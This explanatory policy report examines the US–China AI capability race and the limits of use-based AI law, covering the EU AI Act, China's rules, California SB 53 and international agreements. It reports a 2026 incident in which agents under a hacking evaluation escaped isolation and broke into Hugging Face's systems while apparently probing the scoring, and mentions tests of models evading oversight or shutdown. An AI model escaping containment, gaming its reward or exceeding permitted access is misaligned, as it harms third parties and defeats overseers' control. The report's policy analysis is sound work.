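# The AI capability race between states and the limits of regulating AI applications

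## The layers at which AI can be governed, and what an AI race between states is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming or reading a medical scan. Most AI laws cover products and uses, such as a lender's credit software or a public chatbot. But the ability to build the most advanced systems has become a matter of national power, above all between the United States and China. States compete over what these systems can do, and much of this competition happens before any product exists. It therefore matters how much rules on products and uses can affect the competition, and what treaties, controls on computer chips or limits on development could add.

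### One model, from chips to product

An AI system begins as a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that computers adjust repeatedly during a training run as they process text, images and other data. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, is old by now, but its path from chips to product is well documented.

Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (2023) describes the start of that path. Microsoft had built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use in a data-centre complex west of Des Moines, Iowa. It had more than 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco used it to develop the model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

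*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. During that period, outside specialists from the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could evade human oversight or become hard to shut down, and concluded that it could not. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, without offering it to outsiders. It may come before release or last for the model's whole life.

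GPT-4 reached the public through the chatbot ChatGPT and through an interface that lets other companies' software send it text and receive answers, while the model stays on Microsoft's machines. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with the hardware can run or modify these open-weight models. The last layer is the application layer, where AI reaches users as a product, a service or a specific use. For GPT-4, the products included Microsoft's search assistant and a programming aid.

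A government can attach a rule at any point along the way.

| Point in the model's life | What a rule there can require | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | A licence to export advanced chips or to run a large AI data centre | The power of the hardware |
| Training run | A report to the government, or a licence | Training compute above a set amount (a compute threshold) |
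| Internal testing | Tests for dangerous abilities, with outside experts | Training compute, or early signs of such abilities |
| Internal deployment | An account of how staff use the model and under what safeguards | Use inside the company |
| Release | Safety conditions, or limits on publishing the weights | An offer to outsiders |
| Use in a product | Proof that a medical device works; fair treatment of borrowers | The purpose of the product |

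A rule of the kind in the bottom row is a use-based rule: it depends on what an AI system is for, however capable the model underneath. A capability-level control is a limit on developing or obtaining advanced capability itself, through chips, training runs, research or access to models. Microsoft wanted some of each. It proposed applying existing law to applications, and adding licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train and run them. (Microsoft was of course a likely holder of such licences.)

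Internal deployment is hard to regulate because product law treats development and deployment as separate periods and places a maker's duties at the moment of market entry, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). That suits a product like a toaster, which is not used until it is sold, but a model in internal deployment is already in use. Companies often run versions that comply with any request, and they may let a model write code on their own servers or launch new training runs. Anthropic, another American developer, uses its existing Claude models to help develop the next ones. If AI systems came to do the research that produces more capable AI systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement, a company could repeat the cycle several times without selling anything.

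### Why early rules attached to uses

No general law limits what software may be able to do. Banking law covers a program in a bank, and medical device law covers a program in a pacemaker. Early AI policy took the same approach. In July 2022, the British government stated the principle of regulating "the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). This makes sense because a ban on racial discrimination in mortgage lending still applies when a bank uses AI, and the regulator who enforces it already knows the industry.

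In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* of December 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, argued for regulating only the applications of AI. An electric motor, he wrote, is a technology, while a blender or car built around it is an application, and people can list the benefits and risks only of the application. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can power machinery in a laboratory that makes a bioweapon, so horsepower is a poor measure of risk. Ng thought training compute, which the White House had just adopted as a trigger for reporting duties, was no better. He wanted duties to increase with the danger of the purpose and the number of people reached, so that the operator of a chat service with 100 million users would have more duties than that of a research project with 100.

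Ng still considered a model to be technology, "essentially a piece of math", while a company was testing it in its data centre and no end user had access to it. Every row above "release" in the table therefore covers technology that he did not want to regulate.

Two further beliefs supported Ng's view. One was that licences and reporting duties would protect large companies from new entrants and open-source software. The other was that catastrophe is very unlikely, which he illustrated with a hypothetical calculation whose assumptions he called debatable. He assumed a chance below 1 in 1,000 over a century that a leading AI system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, below 1 in 100 that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and below 1 in 100 that it then gains the means to do so. Multiplied together, these give less than 1 in 10 million. The weakness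 is in the second number, which has to be the chance of failure given that a leading system has already gone rogue. If its rivals were trained similarly, they may well share the flaw, and 1 in 100 is then far too low.

### What general-purpose models changed

Unlike the motor in Ng's analogy, which does one thing, a general-purpose model serves thousands of uses, and it has most of its abilities before anyone chooses a use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had based its case for regulation on this a few months before Ng wrote. It used "frontier AI" for highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. This report uses the broader and more common sense, in which a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time.

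They argue that a rule for hospitals or power grids works when the regulator can say in advance who will use a system and where. Nobody can say this about a general model, because nobody has a full list of what it can do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or modular arithmetic, have appeared quite suddenly in larger models. Other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also keep finding abilities after release. For example, telling a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers.

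Rules on how AI is used are also harder to enforce because models can be copied. In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to create and vastly less to run, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model that February, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Thieves can also take a model before its developer deploys it. Unlike a hospital or a bank, a criminal group or hostile government with a stolen copy is unlikely to follow rules on its use.

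Some of what Anderljung and colleagues wrote supports Ng's case for use-based rules. A model that writes fluent copy can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign, and the developer cannot know in advance which it will be used for. They also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some abilities only show once a million people have the model, which suggests that tests before release will not catch everything. These are reasons to keep use-based rules but not to rely on them alone, and the paper proposed duties during development, at release and afterwards. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so Ng's suspicion about who gains from such duties applies here too, though it bears more on how to write the rules than on whether the danger is real.

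Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed with Ng at the same forum. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) reports his argument that coming general systems "are different" and that the approach of the last fifty years would not be enough. This was a forecast in 2023, but in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm arose from a test that involved no customer or product. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

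Britain's policy of regulating the uses of AI has gradually come under strain. In its white paper of March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the government kept that principle. It conceded that general models needed careful attention but called specific action premature. By February 2024, ministers expected that every country would eventually want mandatory rules on the design and development of such systems. Labour won that year's election with a promise of binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. They suggest that one reason for the delay may have been fear of losing investment, especially American investment, from companies that can easily go elsewhere. The European Union did add duties for general-purpose models to its AI Act while the bill was still under negotiation.

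### What makes competition a race

An AI capability race is a competition in which each state speeds up AI development because it fears a rival's progress or hopes to get ahead of the rival. Some writers hold that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate the rest. This belief can make governments hurry even if it is false. American officials now also use "superintelligence" for advanced AI in general.

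The main participants in the race are the American and Chinese governments and a handful of firms: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, among others, in China. The firms build the models. The governments decide what the firms may sell abroad and how much regulation they face, and increasingly they also determine how urgent the race sounds. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as good as the most competent people at most cognitive tasks.

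It is much less clear whether China is running the same race. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of it in China's public statements or actions, and none of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

People who talk of "winning" also tend to conflate three contests. The first is for capability, or building the strongest models. The second is for adoption, or putting AI to good use in hospitals, factories and offices, and a country can do well in it with models that others have trained. Britain, which does not expect to match the United States or China in building models, has made adoption in public services and business a central aim. The third is for military use, where an army may gain more from a modest system that it has tested and fitted to its weapons than from a more advanced one that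 it has not. Here Rendall and colleagues worry about shorter decision times in a crisis and about AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, dangers that could arise before superintelligence.

The difference matters when people warn that regulation will make a country lose the AI race. A strict rule on AI in medical devices may slow adoption in hospitals, but it has very little effect on the size of the next training run.

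### The gap of layer and the gap of jurisdiction

Rules on uses can fail to restrain the capability race in two ways. First, they don't cover development, so a company can train a model, test it and use it internally before any of these rules apply. Second, one state's law does not bind its rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners on safety, but that this is hard to do beyond a state's borders.

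People sometimes argue that a country should leave the development of AI models unregulated because its rules don't bind other countries. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, made this argument at a Senate hearing on 12 September 2023 (Miller 2023, *Transcript*). He said that governments can effectively regulate the use and deployment of models, but that if people can't create models in the United States, they will create them somewhere else. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells the chips used to create models, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound. The argument is strongest against a limit that one country adopts alone, and much weaker against one that its rivals also accept.

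An American licence requirement for large training runs would restrict AI development in the United States but would not bind laboratories in China. A treaty that kept AI out of nuclear launch decisions would bind both governments but still let them train whatever models they liked. Export controls on chips affect a rival's capability without its consent but do not limit the exporter's own laboratories. To restrict development on both sides, the states would need an agreement on capability itself, such as a moratorium, which is an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development. Each side would also need verification, a way to check that the other was complying.

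## What laws on AI products and uses cover, and what they leave out

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of how far a product law can reach into development, because the EU added rules for general-purpose models to a law about uses. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns uses, banning a few and attaching duties to many more that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the examples of a company that makes CV-screening software and a bank that uses it, both of which have duties under the Act.

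### When the EU AI Act begins to apply

The EU AI Act applies to providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or that put a system into service there (Article 2(1)(a)). A system is the working whole, such as a chatbot with its interface and tools, and the model is the trained component inside it. Placing either on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays (Articles 3(9) and 3(10)). Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use in the EU, including the provider's own use (Article 3(11)). Only systems can be put into service. Article 2(1)(a) therefore does not yet cover a company that has trained a model and done nothing else with it.

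Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes from the Act AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company. The reasons, given in Recital 24, are that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that defence policy is subject to public international law. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

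The word "exclusively" limits this exclusion, so if a company sells one system to an army and to hospitals, the Act still covers the hospitals' use. According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, negotiators settled the exclusion in the last stage of their talks, and the EU's top court could narrow it. The analysis also predicts that authorities will struggle to separate national security from public security, which remains within the Act. That boundary matters much more for police surveillance than for the capability race, because a defence ministry's training run is clearly not police work.

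The Act also excludes some research and development. It does not apply to systems or models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development (Article 2(6)). Nor does it apply to research, testing or development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions (Article 2(8)). The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

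### Whether the Act covers internal use

None of these provisions mentions internal deployment by name. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the matter an open question but argues in detail that the Act does cover it. He reasons from the phrase "own use in the Union" that a company that gives its European staff an unreleased coding agent has supplied an AI system for its own use, and so has put it into service. One objection is that this trigger applies only to systems, while the model matters most in a frontier laboratory. Pistillo replies that a model needs tools, permissions and access to computers to do research, and that once it has them it is part of a system. He then cites Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

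The same recital contains the best counter-argument, which Pistillo leaves to a footnote. The duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the duties do apply where internal processes are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights in the Union. A model that sorts a company's own invoices is therefore exempt. It is much harder to decide whether a model that helps train next year's commercial model is "essential" to that product.

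The exemption may not matter for the strongest models. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not extend it to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models. Pistillo also points out that leaving out internal frontier models would be odd, because the Act would then cover the weak AI systems a company uses internally but not the strong ones.

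The research exclusions are a bigger obstacle, because the internal use that bears most on the race is AI research. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly. Recital 25 separates scientific research from product-oriented research, and he draws the line between them by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research may go as far as full-scale production. By this analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw is scientific research. Finding a better training method for the next commercial model is product-oriented research, so an AI system that does it falls under the Act.

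The analogy is helpful but loose. AI has no obvious equivalent of a tonne, and Pistillo himself notes that the Large Hadron Collider is both scientific and enormous. The exclusion in Article 3(63) is also broader than the one in Article 2(6), because it refers to "research, development or prototyping" and does not require the research to be scientific. A company could argue that a model it never sells and uses only to build other models stays within that exclusion permanently.

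The case is weaker still for systems used outside the Union. The Act applies when a company puts a system to its own use *in the Union*, and Pistillo concedes that it is unclear how courts will read those words. His examples involve a foreign company whose European staff use the internal system, or receive research that the system has produced abroad. A company that keeps both the system and its results in California has a strong argument that the Act does not apply.

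### What the general-purpose chapter adds

The general-purpose chapter comes closest in the Act to a capability-level control. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A stricter category covers models with systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm, for instance from easier development of biological weapons or from loss of control over a model. *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that the Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, that the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, and that a provider may challenge the classification.

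A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will (Article 52). Companies plan their computing budgets well ahead, so the notification can be due before training ends. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model (including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

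A voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to demonstrate compliance, covers more of the development process. Pistillo quotes its requirement that signatories assess risks along the "entire model lifecycle" and proceed with development only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories also have to describe how they have used a model to develop other models, and what techniques they intend to use to develop it over the next six months, including any use of other AI. A European regulator can therefore obtain information about the capability race from an American company.

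The chapter's duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Articles 91 to 93). Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The Commission will follow its July 2025 guidelines when deciding what counts as placing a model on the market, but they do not bind anyone else, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes.

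The EU amended the Act this summer. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment delays high-risk duties, adds two prohibitions and gives new enforcement powers to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, according to the independent guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The exclusions for defence and research remain.

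Even with these powers, the chapter's duties to notify, evaluate and report apply only to providers, and a company becomes a provider by offering the model on the Union market or putting it to use there. The chapter does not require a licence for training runs, so the Commission cannot block a run by refusing one.

### China's measures and the Council of Europe convention

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, have a simpler boundary. Under Article 2, they cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A Chinese laboratory can therefore use a model internally for scientific or commercial work without raising the European arguments about "own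 use".

Once a company does offer a public service, some of its duties also apply to training. Article 7 requires lawful sources for training data, and Article 17 requires a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. These rules can delay a chatbot's release and may well change how a company trains its models. But they mainly concern what the public sees, and a laboratory can build a more capable model without being subject to them.

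The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day. The convention covers activities throughout the life of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whether or not the system has been put on the market. It applies directly to public authorities. For private companies, each state may apply the convention's provisions or take other suitable measures.

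Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes most of the race from its scope. The convention does not cover national defence (Article 3(4)), and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although such activities must still respect international law (Article 3(2)). It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Article 3(3)). That condition is better suited to dangerous tests than the EU's exception for real-world testing, because it depends on the harm a test might do rather than where it takes place. But the convention binds states, and a company has no duty under it until a state passes a law.

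### American state laws and the case for regulating the developer

In the United States, the rules closest to frontier development come from the states. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a model-based rule, meaning one that applies based on a property of the model. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an amendment added the condition that this computing cost at least $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

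In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that regulation should target AI companies rather than models or uses. As an example, they suggest covering companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI, which they expect would include only a handful of firms. One reason for regulating companies is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to capability. A more basic reason is that some dangers do not come from any single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may also run hundreds of small models together, none of which would meet a regulatory threshold alone.

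They compare AI companies with banks. What a manufacturer does after a medicine leaves the factory does not usually make that medicine more dangerous, so regulators can approve medicines product by product. They supervise banks as companies because a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. An AI developer that uses one faulty model to train others, or to watch over its own security, looks more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. Regulating the company would also remove the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A regulator could regularly ask the company what new capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or using.

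California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, combines the two approaches. It covers models above a compute threshold, again 10^26 FLOP, and places its heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and Pistillo cites the clause that extends it to "internal use" of their frontier models (Section 22757.12(a)(10)). They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk. These duties apply even if the developer doesn't sell the model. SB 53 covers internal deployment more clearly than the EU AI Act does.

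New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places duties on large frontier developers, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois SB 315 likewise regulates developers. These laws mostly require companies to plan, disclose and report. They do not cap what a company may build, and they give a state no practical way to supervise a laboratory in Beijing or Hangzhou.

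### A model for a defence ministry

Suppose a defence ministry wants a frontier model for planning operations and finding weaknesses in enemy networks. It may train the model in its own computing centre or pay a company to do so. Nobody offers the model to the public or sells it to another customer.

| Law | What brings an activity within it | The ministry's model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a system or model on the EU market, or putting a system into service in the EU | Outside, as long as its use is exclusively military |
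| China's generative AI measures | A service to the public in mainland China | Outside, because there is no public service |
| Council of Europe convention | Activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Outside, because national defence is excluded |
| California SB 53 | Training a frontier model, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The ministry is outside; a company that trains the model may have duties of its own |
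| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | As in California, once the law is in force |

The EU AI Act's military exclusion is slightly less certain than it looks. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems for military use but doesn't mention models, whereas the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) name both. A lawyer could argue that a contractor who supplies a general-purpose model to a European defence ministry has placed a model on the market, and that no exclusion covers it. The argument would probably fail, because Article 2(3) also preserves the member states' powers over national security, and once the ministry builds the model into a planning tool, that tool is a military system. But if the ministry later lent the tool to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act would apply to that use.

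In California, it matters whether a public computing centre or a contractor trains the model. A private company that trains it is still a frontier developer under SB 53, so its published framework must address risks from its own internal use of the model before handover. The state cannot regulate how the armed forces then use the model, because SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government directly in any case.

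Militaries will probably base most of their models on existing ones. If a ministry adapts a model that its developer also sells in Europe, the general-purpose chapter covers the commercial model, including its development, but not the military version or anything the ministry adds to it. The laws therefore have some effect on a military programme that borrows from industry, but almost no effect on one that a state runs by itself.

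### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion shows what these laws require when a company causes harm before it has a product to sell. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which tests frontier models, also investigated. It reported that the agents were supposed to be isolated and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

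The European Commission holds that AI agents fall under the EU AI Act's existing definitions of systems and models, so a company cannot avoid the Act by calling its product an agent. But Article 2(8) excludes tests done before a system or model reaches the market, except for real-world testing, which Article 3(57) defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A laboratory test that escapes into the real world does not fit that definition well.

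The general-purpose chapter offers a firmer basis. If the agents ran on a model that OpenAI already offered in Europe, the company had to manage the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. If OpenAI was still preparing the model for the European market, its duties would come mainly from the Code's lifecycle commitments. If it meant to use the model only internally in the United States, it may have had no European duties. In any case, the Commission could not yet impose a fine, because its power to do so began about two weeks after OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents.

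California's SB 53 was already in force, and it required OpenAI, as a large developer, to have a framework that covered internal use, including the risk that a model would get around the company's oversight. The law's reporting duty is narrower and applies only to critical safety incidents, which must involve death or bodily injury, a catastrophe that has occurred, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. An intrusion that injures nobody could fall outside this definition. The RAISE Act was not yet in effect, and the Chinese measures did not apply to a test in an American laboratory.

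So the law required OpenAI to consider this kind of danger in advance. It is much less clear that any AI law required the company to contain the agents properly, or to tell anyone when it failed to.

### What use-based rules can still do

Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on AI uses can burden developers as heavily as rules on models, and often more so, because rules on uses cover far more people and activities. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that the Texas legislature considered until March 2025. It would have required a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance or similar things. A "decision" included the small steps towards a larger one, so an employer who posted a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, since an algorithm chooses who sees the post. (The employer in their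 example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger company would have faced the same problem.) Companies that fear such paperwork buy less AI, and developers then earn less from their models.

Use-based rules can affect development, because revenue pays for training runs and a large enough fall in sales would slow them. But reducing sales is a poor way to restrain the race. Banks and employers bear the cost first, and a developer with patient investors or government backing can keep training models. The burden also has little to do with danger, since it would fall on a cautious hospital but not on a laboratory that lets an untested model rewrite its own training code. If only one country loses sales, its rival may benefit.

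Use-based rules also come too late for some dangers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that even well-designed use-based rules are not enough, because only the developer can do much of the necessary work, such as checking training data for hidden vulnerabilities. In another paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive would arise in training, where the eventual user has no way to detect it, and that it makes little sense to regulate use when the user may be the victim. Neither author is an enthusiast for heavy regulation, and Ball proposes that developers could volunteer for private oversight in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

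Regulating the company would close much of the gap left by regulating at the product layer, because its duties would apply before it sold anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, though courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and it would be easy to spot among so few frontier firms. They also admit that the spread of dangerous capabilities to many smaller developers would be a worse problem, and they have no good answer to it. They doubt that strict limits on using and possessing powerful models would work without intensive cooperation between states.

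The EU has most to offer on the gap in jurisdiction. An American or Chinese company that wants European business has to accept EU rules, wherever it trains its models. Ritchie and colleagues list this power to shape markets among the advantages that Britain lacks. Through the general-purpose chapter, the power extends well into the development of foreign models, and the EU doesn't need the consent of Washington or Beijing to use it.

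But this leverage depends on how much the company wants to sell in Europe. A company can release a model there late or not at all, and still use it at home. The more a model is worth for building its successor or for military use, the less European sales matter to the decision to release it there. Market access therefore works best as leverage over commercial models, since a government that trains a model for its own armed forces has no European sales to lose.

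Ng and others who favour use-based rules can also point out that much harmful use is already illegal. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this for identity fraud and for images of child sexual abuse. General law also has an advantage over the AI statutes because it doesn't depend on a product being put on the market. A company that carelessly lets its agents damage someone else's computers may be liable for negligence even if it has never sold the agents. In the Hugging Face case, negligence may be a stronger basis for a claim than anything in the EU AI Act.

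Criminal law is less certain, because hacking offences usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when no employee meant to break in. Both kinds of law also mostly apply after the harm, when there is a victim and a defendant whom a court can reach. They give companies a useful reason to be careful, but they do not make it unlawful to build a more capable model safely and in secret, which is what matters to a state that believes it is in a race.

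## What governments have agreed with one another

A government that wants to limit a rival's AI by law needs the rival's consent. Since 2023, governments have announced many agreements on AI. Most are political statements, which a government can abandon without breaking international law. A treaty is stronger, because each state that ratifies it takes on a legal duty to the others.

An agreement's effect on the capability race also depends on whether it limits AI capability itself or only a use of AI, such as letting software decide whom a weapon attacks. Some agreements limit neither and instead deal with incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into computers in another country.

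| Text | Who accepted it | Legally binding? | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | No | Shared research on risks; no limits |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | 16 companies at first | No | Capability, at thresholds each company sets |
| Paris statement (2025) | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | No | General principles; no limits |
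| New Delhi declaration (2026) | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | No | Access and voluntary projects; no limits |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | The UN General Assembly | No duties on how states develop AI | Evidence and discussion, civilian AI only |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | A Chinese proposal of 2025 | No | Access and common standards |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | States that ratify it | Yes | Activities that could harm rights; defence excluded |
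| REAIM summit texts (2023–2026) | About 60 countries at first, 35 in 2026 | No | Military use |
| US-led political declaration (2023) | More than 50 states, not China or Russia | No | Military use |
| Mandate on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Parties to a 1980 weapons convention | Still open | Use of weapons that select and attack targets |
| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | US and China | No | Use: the decision to launch nuclear weapons |
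| Dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | US and China | No | Incidents |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November 2026) | US and China, by the American account | No, and unwritten | Use |

Only the Seoul commitments limit capability, and companies made them, not states.

### The AI summits

Britain persuaded the United States and China to sign the same text at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The signatories recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to study the risks together, but each remained free to set its own policy.

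In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, went further. They promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether it has crossed them, and no government agreed to enforce the promise. China's government attended the ministers' session but did not sign their statement.

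After that, the summits turned towards economic growth and wider access. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025. Vice-President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill the industry, while the British government wanted more clarity on global governance and more about national security. A year later, in New Delhi, both countries and China signed a declaration. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, but the United States could still sign because the declaration's initiatives were all voluntary.

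### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence on AI's benefits and risks, but it is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The Assembly confined both bodies to civilian AI, which leaves out the military programmes that most worry rival states. The United States voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026. The panel could still help states reach a later agreement, because they can't limit a dangerous ability until they agree on how to recognise it.

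On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. Unlike the Assembly, the Council can impose binding duties on all UN members. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it is unlikely to impose a limit that either opposes.

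China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. It has also proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced the idea in July 2025 and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. The organisation would coordinate standards and help poorer countries gain access to AI. It might reduce the leading states' advantage by spreading capability rather than limiting it.

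### Rules for military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action there. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

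The United States also launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit. The states that endorse it promise to check that new systems comply with the law, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also asked for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the final text of November 2023. An army can keep all these promises while buying the most capable system available, and careful testing may even give it a better one.

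The talks on autonomous weapons have a stronger legal basis, because they take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. International humanitarian law applies to these weapons as to any others, so an army must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. But states have not agreed on a protocol that sets out which autonomous weapons are forbidden.

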